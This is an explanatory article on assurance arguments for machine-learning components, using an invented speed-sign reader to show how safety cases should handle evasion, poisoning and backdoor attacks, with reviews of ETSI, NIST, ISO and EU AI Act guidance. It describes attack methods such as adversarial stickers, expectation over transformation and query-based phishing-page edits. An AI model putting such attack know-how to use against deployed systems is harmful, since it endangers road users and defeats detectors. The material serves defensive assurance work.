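# Assurance Arguments for Machine Learning Components Under Evasion and Poisoning Attacks

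## Assurance arguments and the ways learned components are attacked

An assurance argument is a structured chain of claims, reasoning and evidence that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers have long written such arguments for systems whose failure can injure people. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control now require them, under the name of safety cases. Some of these safety-critical systems now include machine learning components, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following a written specification. A typical one is a camera that reads speed-limit signs for a car. Such a component makes mistakes by accident, but someone can also cause mistakes on purpose, by altering what the camera sees or by tampering with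 its training data. A safety argument for the component therefore has to cover deliberate attacks as well as ordinary hazards such as bad weather.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "the sign reader works in heavy rain". Evidence is a test report, a proof, a maintenance record or anything else a reviewer can inspect. The reasoning explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, establishes the larger claim. Authors often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York began developing in the early 1990s. The Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the symbols. A goal, drawn as a rectangle, holds a claim. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, describes the step from a claim to the smaller claims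 beneath it. A solution, drawn as a circle, refers to a piece of evidence. Context elements specify the conditions under which a claim applies, and an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support.

Here is a small tree for an invented sign reader, with invented numbers:

```
G1  GOAL: The sign reader overstates the posted limit
    on at most 1 sign in 10,000.
 |    C1  CONTEXT: UK public roads, where some signs may
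 |        carry stickers up to a stated size
 |    A1  ASSUMPTION: The car's hazard analysis has found
 |        every way in which a wrong limit can cause harm.
 |
 S1  STRATEGY: Argument over natural variation
     and deliberate attack
      |
      +-- G2  GOAL: The sign reader meets this rate under
      |       natural variation in weather, light and wear.
      |         Sn1  SOLUTION: Road-test report
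      |              (30,000 signs, no overstated limit)
      |
      +-- G3  GOAL: The sign reader meets this rate on signs
              that carry an attacker's stickers.
                Sn2  SOLUTION: Sticker-attack test report
                  ^
                  CG1  CHALLENGE to the step from Sn2 to G3:
                       Stronger sticker attacks exist than
                       the one in the test.
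```

The tree represents the claims that G1 is true if G2 and G3 are both true, and that each report is enough to establish the goal above it. The Assurance Case Working Group stresses that GSN only records an argument and does not make its claims true. Where a reviewer may want reasons to trust a particular link or report, the author can mark it with a black square, called an "assurance claim point", and attach a separate argument for confidence in it.

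CG1 is a defeater, a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence, and each of these calls for a different repair. A photograph of a 30 sign that the camera read as 70 counts against a claim. Proof that test images had leaked into the training set would undermine the evidence. CG1 challenges the inference from the test report to G3, since the testers may have run and recorded their attack correctly. The GSN standard notes that a challenge to evidence is easily confused with a challenge to an inference, which matters because a challenge in the wrong place hides how the damage affects the rest of the tree. If the challenge succeeds, the author crosses out the link. G3 and G1 then have no support, although nobody has found fault with G2.

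### How a classifier learns, and where an attacker can step in

The sign reader is a classifier: a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list, here the possible speed limits. Developers usually build one by supervised learning. They collect pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), in which each x is an image and each y is its label, and they assume that some unknown function f links the two. A training algorithm then searches for a function h that approximates f. It adjusts the parameters θ of h to reduce a loss, which measures how far the outputs of h lie from the labels:

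minimise over θ: (1/n) · Σᵢ loss(h_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The purpose is generalisation, meaning that h should also label images outside the training set correctly. One frame of high-definition video holds more than six million colour values, so even a huge training set covers only a tiny fraction of the possible images. After training, the developers freeze the parameters and install the model in the car, where it labels new frames.

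An attacker can intervene at each of these points. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a model that has already been trained. The changed input, called an adversarial example, is close to the original by some distance measure but receives a different label. For the sign reader, this could be a 30 sign with a few stickers on it. Vassilev and colleagues include stop signs that models mistook for speed-limit signs among the well-known cases. Any claim about evasion depends on the perturbation budget, which is the largest change that a test or proof allows the attacker to make.

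Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker inserts or alters training images or their labels so that training itself produces the fault. In the "clean-label" variant, the attacker controls only the images. Poisoning can also occur in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model by sending updates to a central server, and a hostile device can send a malicious update. The poisoned model may perform badly in general or fail only on a few inputs that the attacker chose.

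A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input carries a trigger, such as a small yellow square in the corner of a sign. The attacker needs access twice, first to plant the behaviour and later to place the trigger in front of the camera. An attacker without access to the developers' data can still plant a backdoor by changing the model's parameters or the training code, which is easiest when the developers pay someone else to do the training. Many developers also start from a model that a supplier has already trained, which could already contain a backdoor. A model with a backdoor can perform as well as a clean one on ordinary images, so a high score on them is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

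An attacker's knowledge matters as much as their access. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the model's architecture and its settings. Few real attackers know this much, but developers test against white-box attacks because they approximate the worst case. White-box attacks include adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and at most can submit inputs and see the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical. Gray-box attackers fall between the two and may know the architecture but not the parameters, or have data similar to the training set. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. G3 in the tree is only a partial threat model because it mentions stickers but doesn't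 specify what the attacker knows or wants.

### The AMLAS method

The best-developed general method for building a safety argument about a learned component is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published it in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), and Paterson's 2025 article applies it to a road-sign detector. Developers follow six stages, returning to an earlier stage whenever a later one exposes a fault in it, and at each stage they fill in a GSN template with their own evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking component, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence produced by the process.

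In stage 1, engineers start with the hazards of the whole system and allocate safety requirements to the component. In the worked example, the detector must find any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres, and it may report a sign that is not there in fewer than 1% of frames. Stage 2 turns these requirements into terms that a machine-learning team can measure. In the example, the detector must have a mean average precision, a score that combines missed signs, false alarms and badly placed bounding boxes, of at least 0.90. The same score must also hold across listed ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

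Stage 3 concerns data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Paterson and colleagues suppose that the images come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that do not occur on British roads. In stage 4 the team trains several candidate models, picks one and logs the reasons for each decision. Stage 5 is verification, by tests on data that the developers have never seen and, where possible, by mathematical proof. Stage 6 covers installation and monitoring. The car's small computer may have to store the model's parameters at lower precision, so the team repeats the verification on that hardware.

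### Weather or an opponent

The argument template in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, a 2020 forerunner of AMLAS by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, includes the claim "The MLM is sufficiently robust", where MLM stands for the machine-learnt model. A supporting claim specifies robustness "to real-world situations". In AMLAS itself, the safety requirements must always include robustness requirements, and the argument must contain a claim that the model satisfies them.

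The evidence for that claim is almost entirely about natural variation. Hawkins and colleagues define robustness as good performance on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data, and their examples are flooded roads and sensor failure. In Picardi and colleagues' example, accuracy must stay at 0.98 or above with a scratch of up to 1 mm on the camera lens. Their evidence comes from synthetic scratches in the training data and laboratory tests with physically scratched lenses. Paterson's article asks for an "adversarial mindset" in collecting verification data, but the phrase refers to hard, realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The list of conditions grades damage to the sign as none, minor or severe, but none of these tests includes damage designed to make the detector commit a particular mistake.

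For a requirement about "adversarial inputs", Picardi's group propose a mathematical proof that no small change to the input alters the output. Such a proof covers every change within a set limit, or budget, whether the change comes from noise or an attacker. However, their example has no threat model, and a budget that allows only small changes to each pixel does not cover a sticker, which changes a few pixels a great deal. Paterson and colleagues add that these proofs do not yet scale to many of the networks in industrial use, and that a mathematically convenient budget can fail to reflect the meaning of the image.

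The worked example treats the data and the model's origins the same way. To guard against labelling errors, it relies on training the labellers and spot-checking their work. These are sensible precautions against honest mistakes, but a clean-label poisoned image has a correct label and would pass. The developers also start from the parameters of a network previously used in an autonomous truck, and justify this by the similarity of the driving scenes. The example does not address whether someone might have tampered with those parameters.

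AMLAS can still be used where an attacker is a concern. Hawkins's group allow security requirements in the safety case when these affect how dangerous the component's output is, and stickers that make it read a 30 as a 70 clearly do. Whoever writes the argument has to provide the threat model and the evidence. The rest of the safety case cannot come from the security literature, since Vassilev and colleagues place ordinary inaccuracy outside the scope of their field.

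### Why ordinary failure rates do not carry over

Someone might hope to cover attacks with the statistics already in hand. The invented road test in the tree recorded no overstated limit on 30,000 signs. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a clean run of that length would occur with probability 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the test gives fairly good support to G2. The calculation assumes that the test signs are independent draws from the same population that the car will meet. An attacker breaks that assumption by choosing the inputs. The two situations call for different quantities:

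ordinary error = P[ h(x) ≠ f(x) ]

error under attack = P[ some change δ within the budget gives h(x + δ) ≠ f(x) ]

In both quantities, x is an image from ordinary use and f(x) is the sign's true meaning. The second quantity cannot be smaller than the first, because an attacker may leave the image unchanged. Apart from that, the first places no limit on the second. A model can be right on nearly every ordinary image while almost every one of those images has a neighbour within the attacker's budget that the model misreads. Road testing would rarely hit these neighbours, which an attacker searches for.

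More road testing does not close the gap, because it keeps measuring the first quantity. A more systematic test set does not close it either. Hawkins and colleagues describe a set that covers 43 kinds of sign across seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion, for a total of 16,856 combinations. This is a demanding check on completeness, but an attacker can use a pattern that fits none of these categories.

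Safety engineers also count on errors being scattered, but an attack concentrates them. A car sees the same sign in many frames, so it has many chances to read it correctly. If it misread each frame independently 5% of the time, the chance of ten misreadings in a row would be about one in ten trillion. Natural failures are not that independent, since fog lasts from one frame to the next, but an attacker deliberately places a sticker so that it appears in every frame. The attacker also chooses the kind of error. Hawkins's group observe that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 matters less than reading it as 70. Ordinary mistakes include some of each, but an attacker who wants a crash will aim for 70 and can print a pattern that works and stick it on every 40 mph sign in town.

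So G3 needs evidence of its own, from attacks or proofs, and this evidence can quickly become outdated. Researchers have often broken defences for learned components soon after they were published. Vassilev and colleagues give part of the reason. Cryptographers can often prove an algorithm secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for widely used learning algorithms, so engineers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may show that they don't. A sticker-attack report can therefore be accurate when a reviewer accepts it but fail to support G3 a year later because someone has published a better attack, even if the car hasn't changed.

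## Stating a claim with a named attacker and a named harm

G3 in the example tree concerns "signs that carry an attacker's stickers", and a reviewer cannot tell what result would prove it false. If testers fooled the sign reader with a sticker covering half the sign, the developer could reply that nobody meant stickers that large. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a claim about a defence is often either impossible or trivial to refute. "The model is robust" can be both, because the developer can dismiss any attack as unfair and a critic can refute the claim by painting over the whole sign.

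According to *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), most researchers call a network robust if it correctly labels a certain percentage of test inputs after an attacker has modified them, and it remains unclear how this definition applies to vision systems in real use. A safety claim has to connect that percentage to a particular road, attacker and injury.

### A bad claim and a better one

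Other software in the car finds a sign in the video and passes the sign reader a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which holds 150,528 colour values. The reader labels the image with one of the UK speed limits, and the cruise control treats that label as its maximum speed. The developers trained the first version on 50,000 labelled images, and they retrain the reader every week on new images from customers' cars. A digital map gives the car a second source for the limit. These details are invented, and so are the numbers in the two claims below.

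```
BAD CLAIM
The sign reader is robust to adversarial attacks
(robust accuracy 94%).

BETTER CLAIM (replaces G3)
Component and use     Version 12 of the reader, which sets the
                      cruise control's limit on UK public roads
Attacker's goal       Make the reader report a higher limit than
                      the sign shows
Knowledge and access  Knows the model's parameters and training data;
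                      can touch signs, but not the car, its software
                      or the training data
Permitted changes     Flat stickers of any colour and pattern on
                      up to 10% of the sign's face
Harm                  A speeding car injures someone
Threshold             Such stickers exist for at most 1 sign in 100,
                      judged by the reading the car acts on
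Period of validity    Until the next weekly retraining, or until
                      someone publishes a stronger sticker attack
```

The bad claim leaves open whether the attacker could change each pixel slightly or cover the sign, and whether the other 6% are 70s read as 60s or 30s read as 70s. Testers could refute the better claim. If they picked 1,000 signs at random and found working stickers within the limits for 30 of them, that would be strong evidence that the true rate is above the claimed threshold of 1 in 100.

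The goal and the harm need separate entries because the same harm can happen in other ways. Suppose the car leaves a 70 road and enters a 30 zone. If an attacker hides the 30 sign from the sign-finding software, the sign-reading software never receives an image and makes no mistake, but the cruise control stays at 70. The author therefore needs another goal in the tree for the sign-finding software. Carlini's group give an opposite example from malware detection, where defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, and not about the reverse.

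The better claim assumes an attacker who knows almost everything about the model. Carlini and colleagues recommend this, following Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a defence must not depend on keeping its design secret. A defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. The reader's parameters are a poor secret because every customer's car contains a copy. Robustness against this attacker also covers attackers who know less, but the reverse is not true. An author who assumes the attacker doesn't know the parameters has to add their secrecy to the tree as an assumption.

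G3 originally had the same threshold as G1, 1 in 10,000. To support that by testing, the team would have to attack about 30,000 signs without a single success. The author can justify a looser threshold by estimating how many signs attackers will alter. If 1 sign in 1,000 carries such stickers and they work on 1 in 100 of those, attacks add 1 in 100,000 to the overall error rate. That is a tenth of what G1 allows, so the author has to tighten G2 slightly, to about 1 in 11,000. The estimate that attackers alter 1 sign in 1,000 also goes into the tree as an assumption. It is weak because it is a guess about how people will behave, and a pattern posted online could make it wrong within days.

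An attack outside the permitted changes, such as a poster covering the whole sign, does not refute the better claim. Carlini and colleagues regard such an attack on a published defence as useful research but not as a break, because it falls outside the defence's claim. That rule is fair to the developers, but cars will still encounter posters. In the tree, the poster is a defeater for the step from G2 and G3 to G1, because those two goals together do not cover every deliberate attack.

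### What the attacker may change

Permitted changes are the hardest entry to write. In most research on images, the attacker may add any change δ to the image x as long as ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, which means that no colour value moves by more than ε, for example 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. This limit is precise but unrealistic for the sign reader, because someone able to adjust individual pixels of the 224 × 224 image would already have access to the car's software and could change the label directly.

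If the sign fills the image, stickers on 10% of its face cover about 5,000 of the 50,176 pixels and can turn each of them from black to white. Such changes are far outside the pixel budget and beyond what robustness certificates usually cover. However, the sticker attacker cannot make every small pixel change, because the other 90% of the sign is out of reach. Neither set of permitted changes contains the other, so a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other.

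Stickers also have to keep working as the car approaches, while the angle, distance and light change. Vassilev and colleagues describe a method for this called expectation over transformation. Instead of fitting the pattern to one photograph, the attacker looks for the pattern that raises the model's loss most on average over many simulated views:

maximise over δ: average over views t of loss( h(t(x + δ)), y )

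Here t might rotate, shrink or darken the altered sign, and y is the correct label. The sign reader's testers need to vary the sign in the same ways when they fit a sticker. A sticker fitted to a single photograph would probably fail on the road, making the reader look safer than it is. Physical attacks have also misled face recognition, for example with printed spectacle frames.

For programs and web pages, the distance between the original and the altered input hardly matters. An attacker can change malware extensively as long as it still does its damage, and a phishing page, which imitates a real site to steal passwords, has to load and look like that site. Vassilev and colleagues note that attack methods developed for images often produce impossible inputs in these domains, such as network traffic that breaks its own format rules. *Raze to the Ground* (2023) avoids this by restricting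 the attacker to HTML edits that preserve a page's function and appearance by design. An automatic search combines these edits by querying the detector, without knowledge of its internals, and it defeated state-of-the-art phishing detectors. A claim about such a detector should list the permitted kinds of edit rather than a distance.

### The dispute over small changes

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that most research on defences has studied the wrong attacker. They sort attackers into five groups by what they may submit. The first may change a given image only in ways a person cannot detect. The second may make any change that preserves the content, such as oddly cropping a pirated boxing match while keeping the fight visible. The third may submit any input that does not look suspicious, the fourth any input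 that carries a required payload, such as a spam advertisement, and the fifth anything at all. They searched for a real system whose attacker would need undetectable changes and found none, although well over fifty recent papers had assumed roughly that restriction.

Their main example is the altered stop sign that many of these papers mention. An attacker who wants a crash could cover the sign with a picture of another one, put a bag over it or knock it down, none of which requires knowledge of machine learning. They also point out that pixel distance is a poor measure of what people notice, since shifting a whole image by one pixel is barely visible but counts as a large change. In one experiment they tested a well-known defence for handwritten digits that nobody had broken within its limit on pixel changes. The defence failed every time when they changed only the background and left the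 digit legible. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle usually worked too, after a median of six tries.

Carlini and colleagues reply that the small-change model is useful because it is precise, so researchers can measure progress against it. They concede that it is highly limited and that passing a small-change test does not imply robustness to realistic attacks. But they consider it almost certain that a model that fails against small changes will also fail against realistic attacks, so the test can serve as a minimum requirement. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of both papers, originally proposed the small-change measure as a toy problem, hoping that solutions would generalise, but Gilmer and colleagues judge that they haven't.

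The two positions are compatible, but "almost certain" rests on experience, not logic. The sticker attacker can't make most small pixel changes, so a reader that fails the pixel test could in principle still resist stickers. In the example, failing the pixel test is a good reason to doubt the better claim and to attack harder with stickers, but passing it gives the claim almost no support.

Gilmer's simpler attacks also belong in the tree, but in different places. A bag over the sign leaves the sign reader with nothing to read, so the sign-finding software and the map have to handle that attack. A genuine-looking 70 sign pasted over a 30 would fool a careful human driver too, so improving the sign reader would not help, and only a check against the map could catch it.

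### What real attackers have done

Evidence from systems that criminals do attack favours Gilmer's side. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples or from gradients, which most published attacks calculate to decide how to change each pixel. They then examined data from a security company's phishing detector, which passes pages to human analysts when it is uncertain. Vassilev and colleagues report that Apruzzese's team found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain samples, and that the attackers had made them with simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring. The team's slides list 9,000 uncertain samples in July 2022 alone, so the share of about 2% is only a rough guide. Most of the uncertain pages were unlike anything in the training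 data.

This sample contains only pages that left the detector uncertain, so it would miss a sophisticated attack that made the detector confidently accept a page. The case is therefore good evidence that attackers use simple tricks, but much weaker evidence that they use nothing else. The researchers say they can't yet prove whether attackers also use more sophisticated methods. For detectors of network intrusions, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the argument that outsiders have no access to a deployed detector's gradients and that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using them.

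Many people will try to fool face recognition when there is money in it. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a service that verifies identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or used deepfakes or pictures of someone else, mostly to claim unemployment benefits. According to prosecutors, one man later got fake driving licences through the checks using wigs, as part of a fraud worth $2.5 million. The 80,000 figure includes only attempts that the company noticed, so it doesn't show how many succeeded.

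Apruzzese's group conclude that a threat model should cover the whole system and the resources an attack takes, including the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The group also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. An assurance author can use that to decide which attacks to test first, but it does not justify leaving the knowledgeable attacker out of a claim about injuries. Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone has much financial motive to crash cars. That doubt is relevant to the estimate of 1 altered sign in 1,000, but not to how the sign reader handles an altered sign.

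### Tests on commercial cars

Traffic sign recognition is one of the few areas where researchers have tested published attacks on commercial products. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that specially printed speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's system in real driving, although the attackers did not know its internals. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a broader test on four recent car models from leading US brands.

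They rebuilt three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the camera. Since the cars' software is secret, they designed the stickers on two public models and relied on transfer, where an attack built on one model also works against another. They put altered STOP and 25 mph signs on the roof of a car park and drove past at 5 mph on sunny afternoons. Not every car reads both kinds of sign, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model, and they drove past three times for each. An attack counted as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

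All three runs failed in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded in the other two, which both used the STOP sign and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. None of the 18 combinations with a speed-limit sign succeeded.

Part of the explanation may be that three of the four cars remember a sign until they have passed it, even if it has been out of sight for a minute. A hiding attack then has to work during the entire approach, because a single clear view of about a second can be enough for the car to store the sign. An attack that makes the car see a sign that isn't there needs to work only once. Wang and colleagues express this in a formula. If an attack succeeds with probability p in each of m stretches of the approach, then:

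hiding succeeds with probability pᵐ

faking a sign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With p = 0.5 and m = 5, these come to about 3% and 97%, although both attacks fool the model half the time. The formula treats the stretches as independent, which is doubtful when the same sticker stays in view, but the direction of the effect is clear. When the researchers applied a version of it to one of the three attacks, with full knowledge of the model, a 57% success rate per frame became 6.6% per approach.

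The low rates in the car tests are not evidence for the better claim about the invented sign reader. The claim assumes an attacker who knows the parameters, while Wang's attacker had to guess them. The claim is also about misreading, and Wang and colleagues tested only hiding. They leave misreading to future work because the effect of the car's memory depends on a design choice. If a later reading replaces an earlier one, a speed-limit sticker only has to work in the last stretch before the car passes the sign. If the car keeps the first reading, the sticker only has to work at a distance, where the sign is small in the image. The developers of the sign reader know which rule their car follows, so their testers can concentrate the attack on the matching part of the approach.

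## Using standards and official guidance as a template

The better claim depends on an attacker, a set of permitted changes and a threshold that its writer had to choose without outside help. An official document could settle some of these choices by supplying a vocabulary, a list of required development activities, a test method or a pass threshold. A threshold would help most, because reviewers would no longer need to ask why the writer chose 1 sign in 100. None of the documents below sets a pass threshold for deliberate attacks on learned components.

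### ETSI's baseline requirements

The fullest list of activities is in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). ETSI is one of three bodies that the EU recognises as setting European standards. It adopted this one on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. According to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article by the British trade association techUK, the standard builds on a UK government code of practice and on guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies.

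The standard has 13 principles, which run from design to disposal, each with numbered provisions. Provisions that use "shall" are requirements, while those that use "should" are recommendations that a company can ignore and still conform. ETSI divides most of the duties between developers, who create or adapt a model, and system operators, who build it into a product and maintain it. A supplier that trains the sign reader would be a developer, and the car maker that installs it would be a system operator, though one company can be both.

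Provision 5.1.2-2 comes closest to G3. It requires both groups to build AI systems that can "withstand adversarial AI attacks" and cope with unexpected inputs and failures. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to make a model err through specially crafted inputs, and it counts data poisoning as one type. Like the bad claim about the sign reader, the provision fails to describe the attacker or specify a perturbation budget or success rate.

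The developer has to fill this gap with a threat model. Provision 5.1.3-1 requires developers and system operators to analyse threats, and recommends that they consider attacks specific to AI. ETSI's examples are data poisoning and two privacy attacks that extract information about the training data, model inversion and membership inference. Evasion is not listed, so a team that used the examples as a checklist might protect the privacy of its road-sign photographs but overlook attacks that place stickers on the signs.

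Provision 5.2.1-4.1 requires the team to check and sanitise data, and to do so again whenever it revises the model in response to user feedback or continuous learning, which for the sign reader is every week. ETSI's definition of sanitisation includes removing malicious content, but the standard does not specify how to recognise such content or what share of it a check must catch. This matters even if an attacker can only alter signs, because a customer's car may photograph an altered sign and the photograph can join next week's training set.

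Provision 5.2.4-2 requires developers to document where public training data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it, because ETSI says they will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". ETSI recommends recording at least the source and the date and time, so that a company can check whether it used data later reported as poisoned. These records support a claim that the company could trace an attack, but they do little to show that it would prevent one. The provision doesn't cover images from customers' cars, but ETSI separately requires an audit trail for all datasets and recommends recording the sources of operational feedback, which would cover them.

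The testing provisions in 5.2.5 have a similar gap. Developers shall test every model they release as part of a security assessment, and system operators shall test the system before deployment. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that the testers be independent and have relevant skills. It does not specify which attacks they should try or what result is good enough, so a sticker test that fooled the reader on 400 of 1,000 signs would satisfy the testing requirement as well as one that fooled it on none.

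Under provision 5.1.3-1.3, the operator chooses its response to such a result by weighing cost and other considerations, in line with its "corporate risk tolerance". That is reasonable when a company is protecting its own assets, but a speeding car endangers people who had no say in that tolerance, so the threshold for G3 has to come from the hazard analysis.

In provision 5.1.3-4 of EN 304 223, ETSI warns that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" despite the controls, presumably compared with ordinary software. An author can use this warning as a defeater for any step from "conforms to EN 304 223" to "is secure". The chair of the committee behind the standard was less cautious when ETSI (2026) announced it, saying that organisations could have "full confidence" in AI systems that are secure by design.

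### What an assessor would accept

EN 304 223 contains no general list of evidence that would show a system meets its provisions. ETSI points to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating AI systems against the standard. In January 2026, techUK described the companion as still in development. ETSI's *A world first* (2026), published in May, mentions an implementation guide and a mapping to the EU AI Act but no conformance document. Until assessors have an agreed method, two of them could ask for different evidence for the same sign reader under provision 5.1.2-2.

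Another ETSI specification, TS 104 008, does list types of evidence, though it covers AI audits in general. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (2026) describes its method of repeated assessment cycles. In each cycle, software gathers logs, test results, model parameters and data samples, compares them with set requirements and updates the system's conformity status. A cycle can start on a schedule or after an event such as a model update, so each weekly retraining of the sign reader would start one. ETSI (2026) argued when it announced the specification that one-time audits are no longer enough for systems that keep changing.

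The company derives the thresholds for these checks from the requirements and risks of its own system. A passing status for version 13 of the sign reader would therefore mean that it had met limits its makers chose. If those limits covered only clean accuracy, the share of ordinary signs that the reader gets right, the status could stay positive even if the stickers fooled the reader on every sign. The specification allows outside auditors instead of self-assessment, and they could object to the chosen limits.

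Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems* describes TR 103 910, which contains metrics for correctness, robustness and security. It also contains testing methods such as risk-based testing, which concentrates effort where failure would do the most damage. An author can take a metric for G3 from TR 103 910, but still has to decide what value is acceptable.

Conventional security products can undergo a more demanding assessment. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme (ISO/IEC 15408), an outside laboratory examines a product's documents and also tries to break the product. In June 2026, ISO listed notes on applying these criteria to AI (ISO/IEC 26160) as under development, and a working group had prepared a draft. If the project succeeds, an evaluator's attack on the sign reader could become part of a standard assessment.

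### NIST's catalogue and its limits

The NIST taxonomy gives each class of attack a definition and an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion and NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning, so the supplier, car maker and reviewer can be sure that they mean the same thing. An assurance argument should cite the edition it uses, because NIST intends to keep updating the document. ETSI's standard refers to the 2023 edition, although the 2025 edition came out nine months before ETSI adopted the standard.

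The author can also use the catalogue to look for missing goals by asking whether each class of attack could make the car drive too fast. Model extraction, which means copying a model by querying it, adds nothing in the example because the better claim already assumes that the attacker knows the parameters. But the tree has no goal for energy-latency attacks, which use up a model's computing time. If a crafted input delayed the reader as the car left a 70 road and entered a 30 zone, the cruise control might stay at 70 even though the reader had made no mistake. Testers would need to find out whether a sticker could cause such a delay.

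Under AMLAS, the team already repeats its verification on the car's own computer, which may store the parameters at lower precision. Vassilev and colleagues add that the resulting rounding errors can make a model easier to attack. The sticker test therefore has to use the installed version too.

The taxonomy identifies three defences against evasion that have proved resilient: training on adversarial examples with their correct labels, certificates based on adding random noise to the input, and formal verification, which mathematically proves properties of a network's outputs. Vassilev's group note that these require more computation and that improving robustness usually reduces accuracy to some extent.

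Some of the limits they describe are theoretical. One result shows that no model used as a filter can block every impermissible output. Another shows that if a language model has any chance of behaving in a certain way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour, so training that makes it rarer does not remove it. Both results concern systems that generate text and have little bearing on a classifier that chooses from a short list of speed limits.

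Other results are more relevant to the sign reader. Researchers have proved that defences cannot always stop an attacker from poisoning a whole subgroup of inputs, which for the sign reader might be every 30 sign at dusk. Undetectable backdoors are also possible in theory, although Vassilev and colleagues leave open whether the construction is practical. An author can treat these results as defeaters for sweeping claims, such as "our inspection proves that the model has no backdoor". They do not show that the sign reader contains a backdoor, or that a particular attacker could plant one.

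Vassilev's group still consider testing worthwhile. Attack tests before release can close off many routes and make an attack more trouble than most attackers will take. But where models make high-stakes decisions, the group advise organisations to consider measures beyond testing, such as the digital map in the example. The taxonomy is voluntary and has no legal force. It lets each organisation decide what level of risk is acceptable, because this depends on the use.

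### International standards and the AI Act

ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks, which most image classifiers use. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess robustness. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods to establish properties of a network over a whole region of inputs. For the sign reader, the author would have to define that region, for example every image within a given pixel budget, and decide how many signs the property must hold for. ISO/IEC 27090, a project of the security committee that is also working on the Common Criteria notes, gives guidance on threats to AI systems.

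For road vehicles, the nearest sector document is ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 as a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue before it has a full standard. It includes guidance on building an assurance argument for an AI component, so it is a natural template for the overall tree. However, it mainly covers development errors, hardware faults and inadequate performance. Vehicle cyber security has its own standard, ISO/SAE 21434, which covers a car's electronics in general. G3 has to connect the two standards, because a sticker is a security attack that produces a safety failure.

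The EU AI Act is the only law among these documents. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components and adversarial examples. The article does not give a numerical threshold for "appropriate". According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

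A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally accepted for a particular law, is presumed to comply with that law. According to ETSI's May 2026 article, JTC 21, a joint committee of the other two European standards bodies, is developing standards for the AI Act. ETSI describes EN 304 223 as positioned to support the Act's cyber security provisions, but does not claim that following it brings a presumption of compliance.

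The sign reader's author can't rely on Article 15 in any case, because the example concerns UK roads, where the Act does not apply. Even in the EU, the Act leaves cars mostly to vehicle-approval law, though it requires legislators to take its high-risk requirements into account when they write new vehicle rules. Article 15 is still useful as a list of attacks that a European regulator is likely to ask about.

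### Provision 5.1.2-2 for the sign reader

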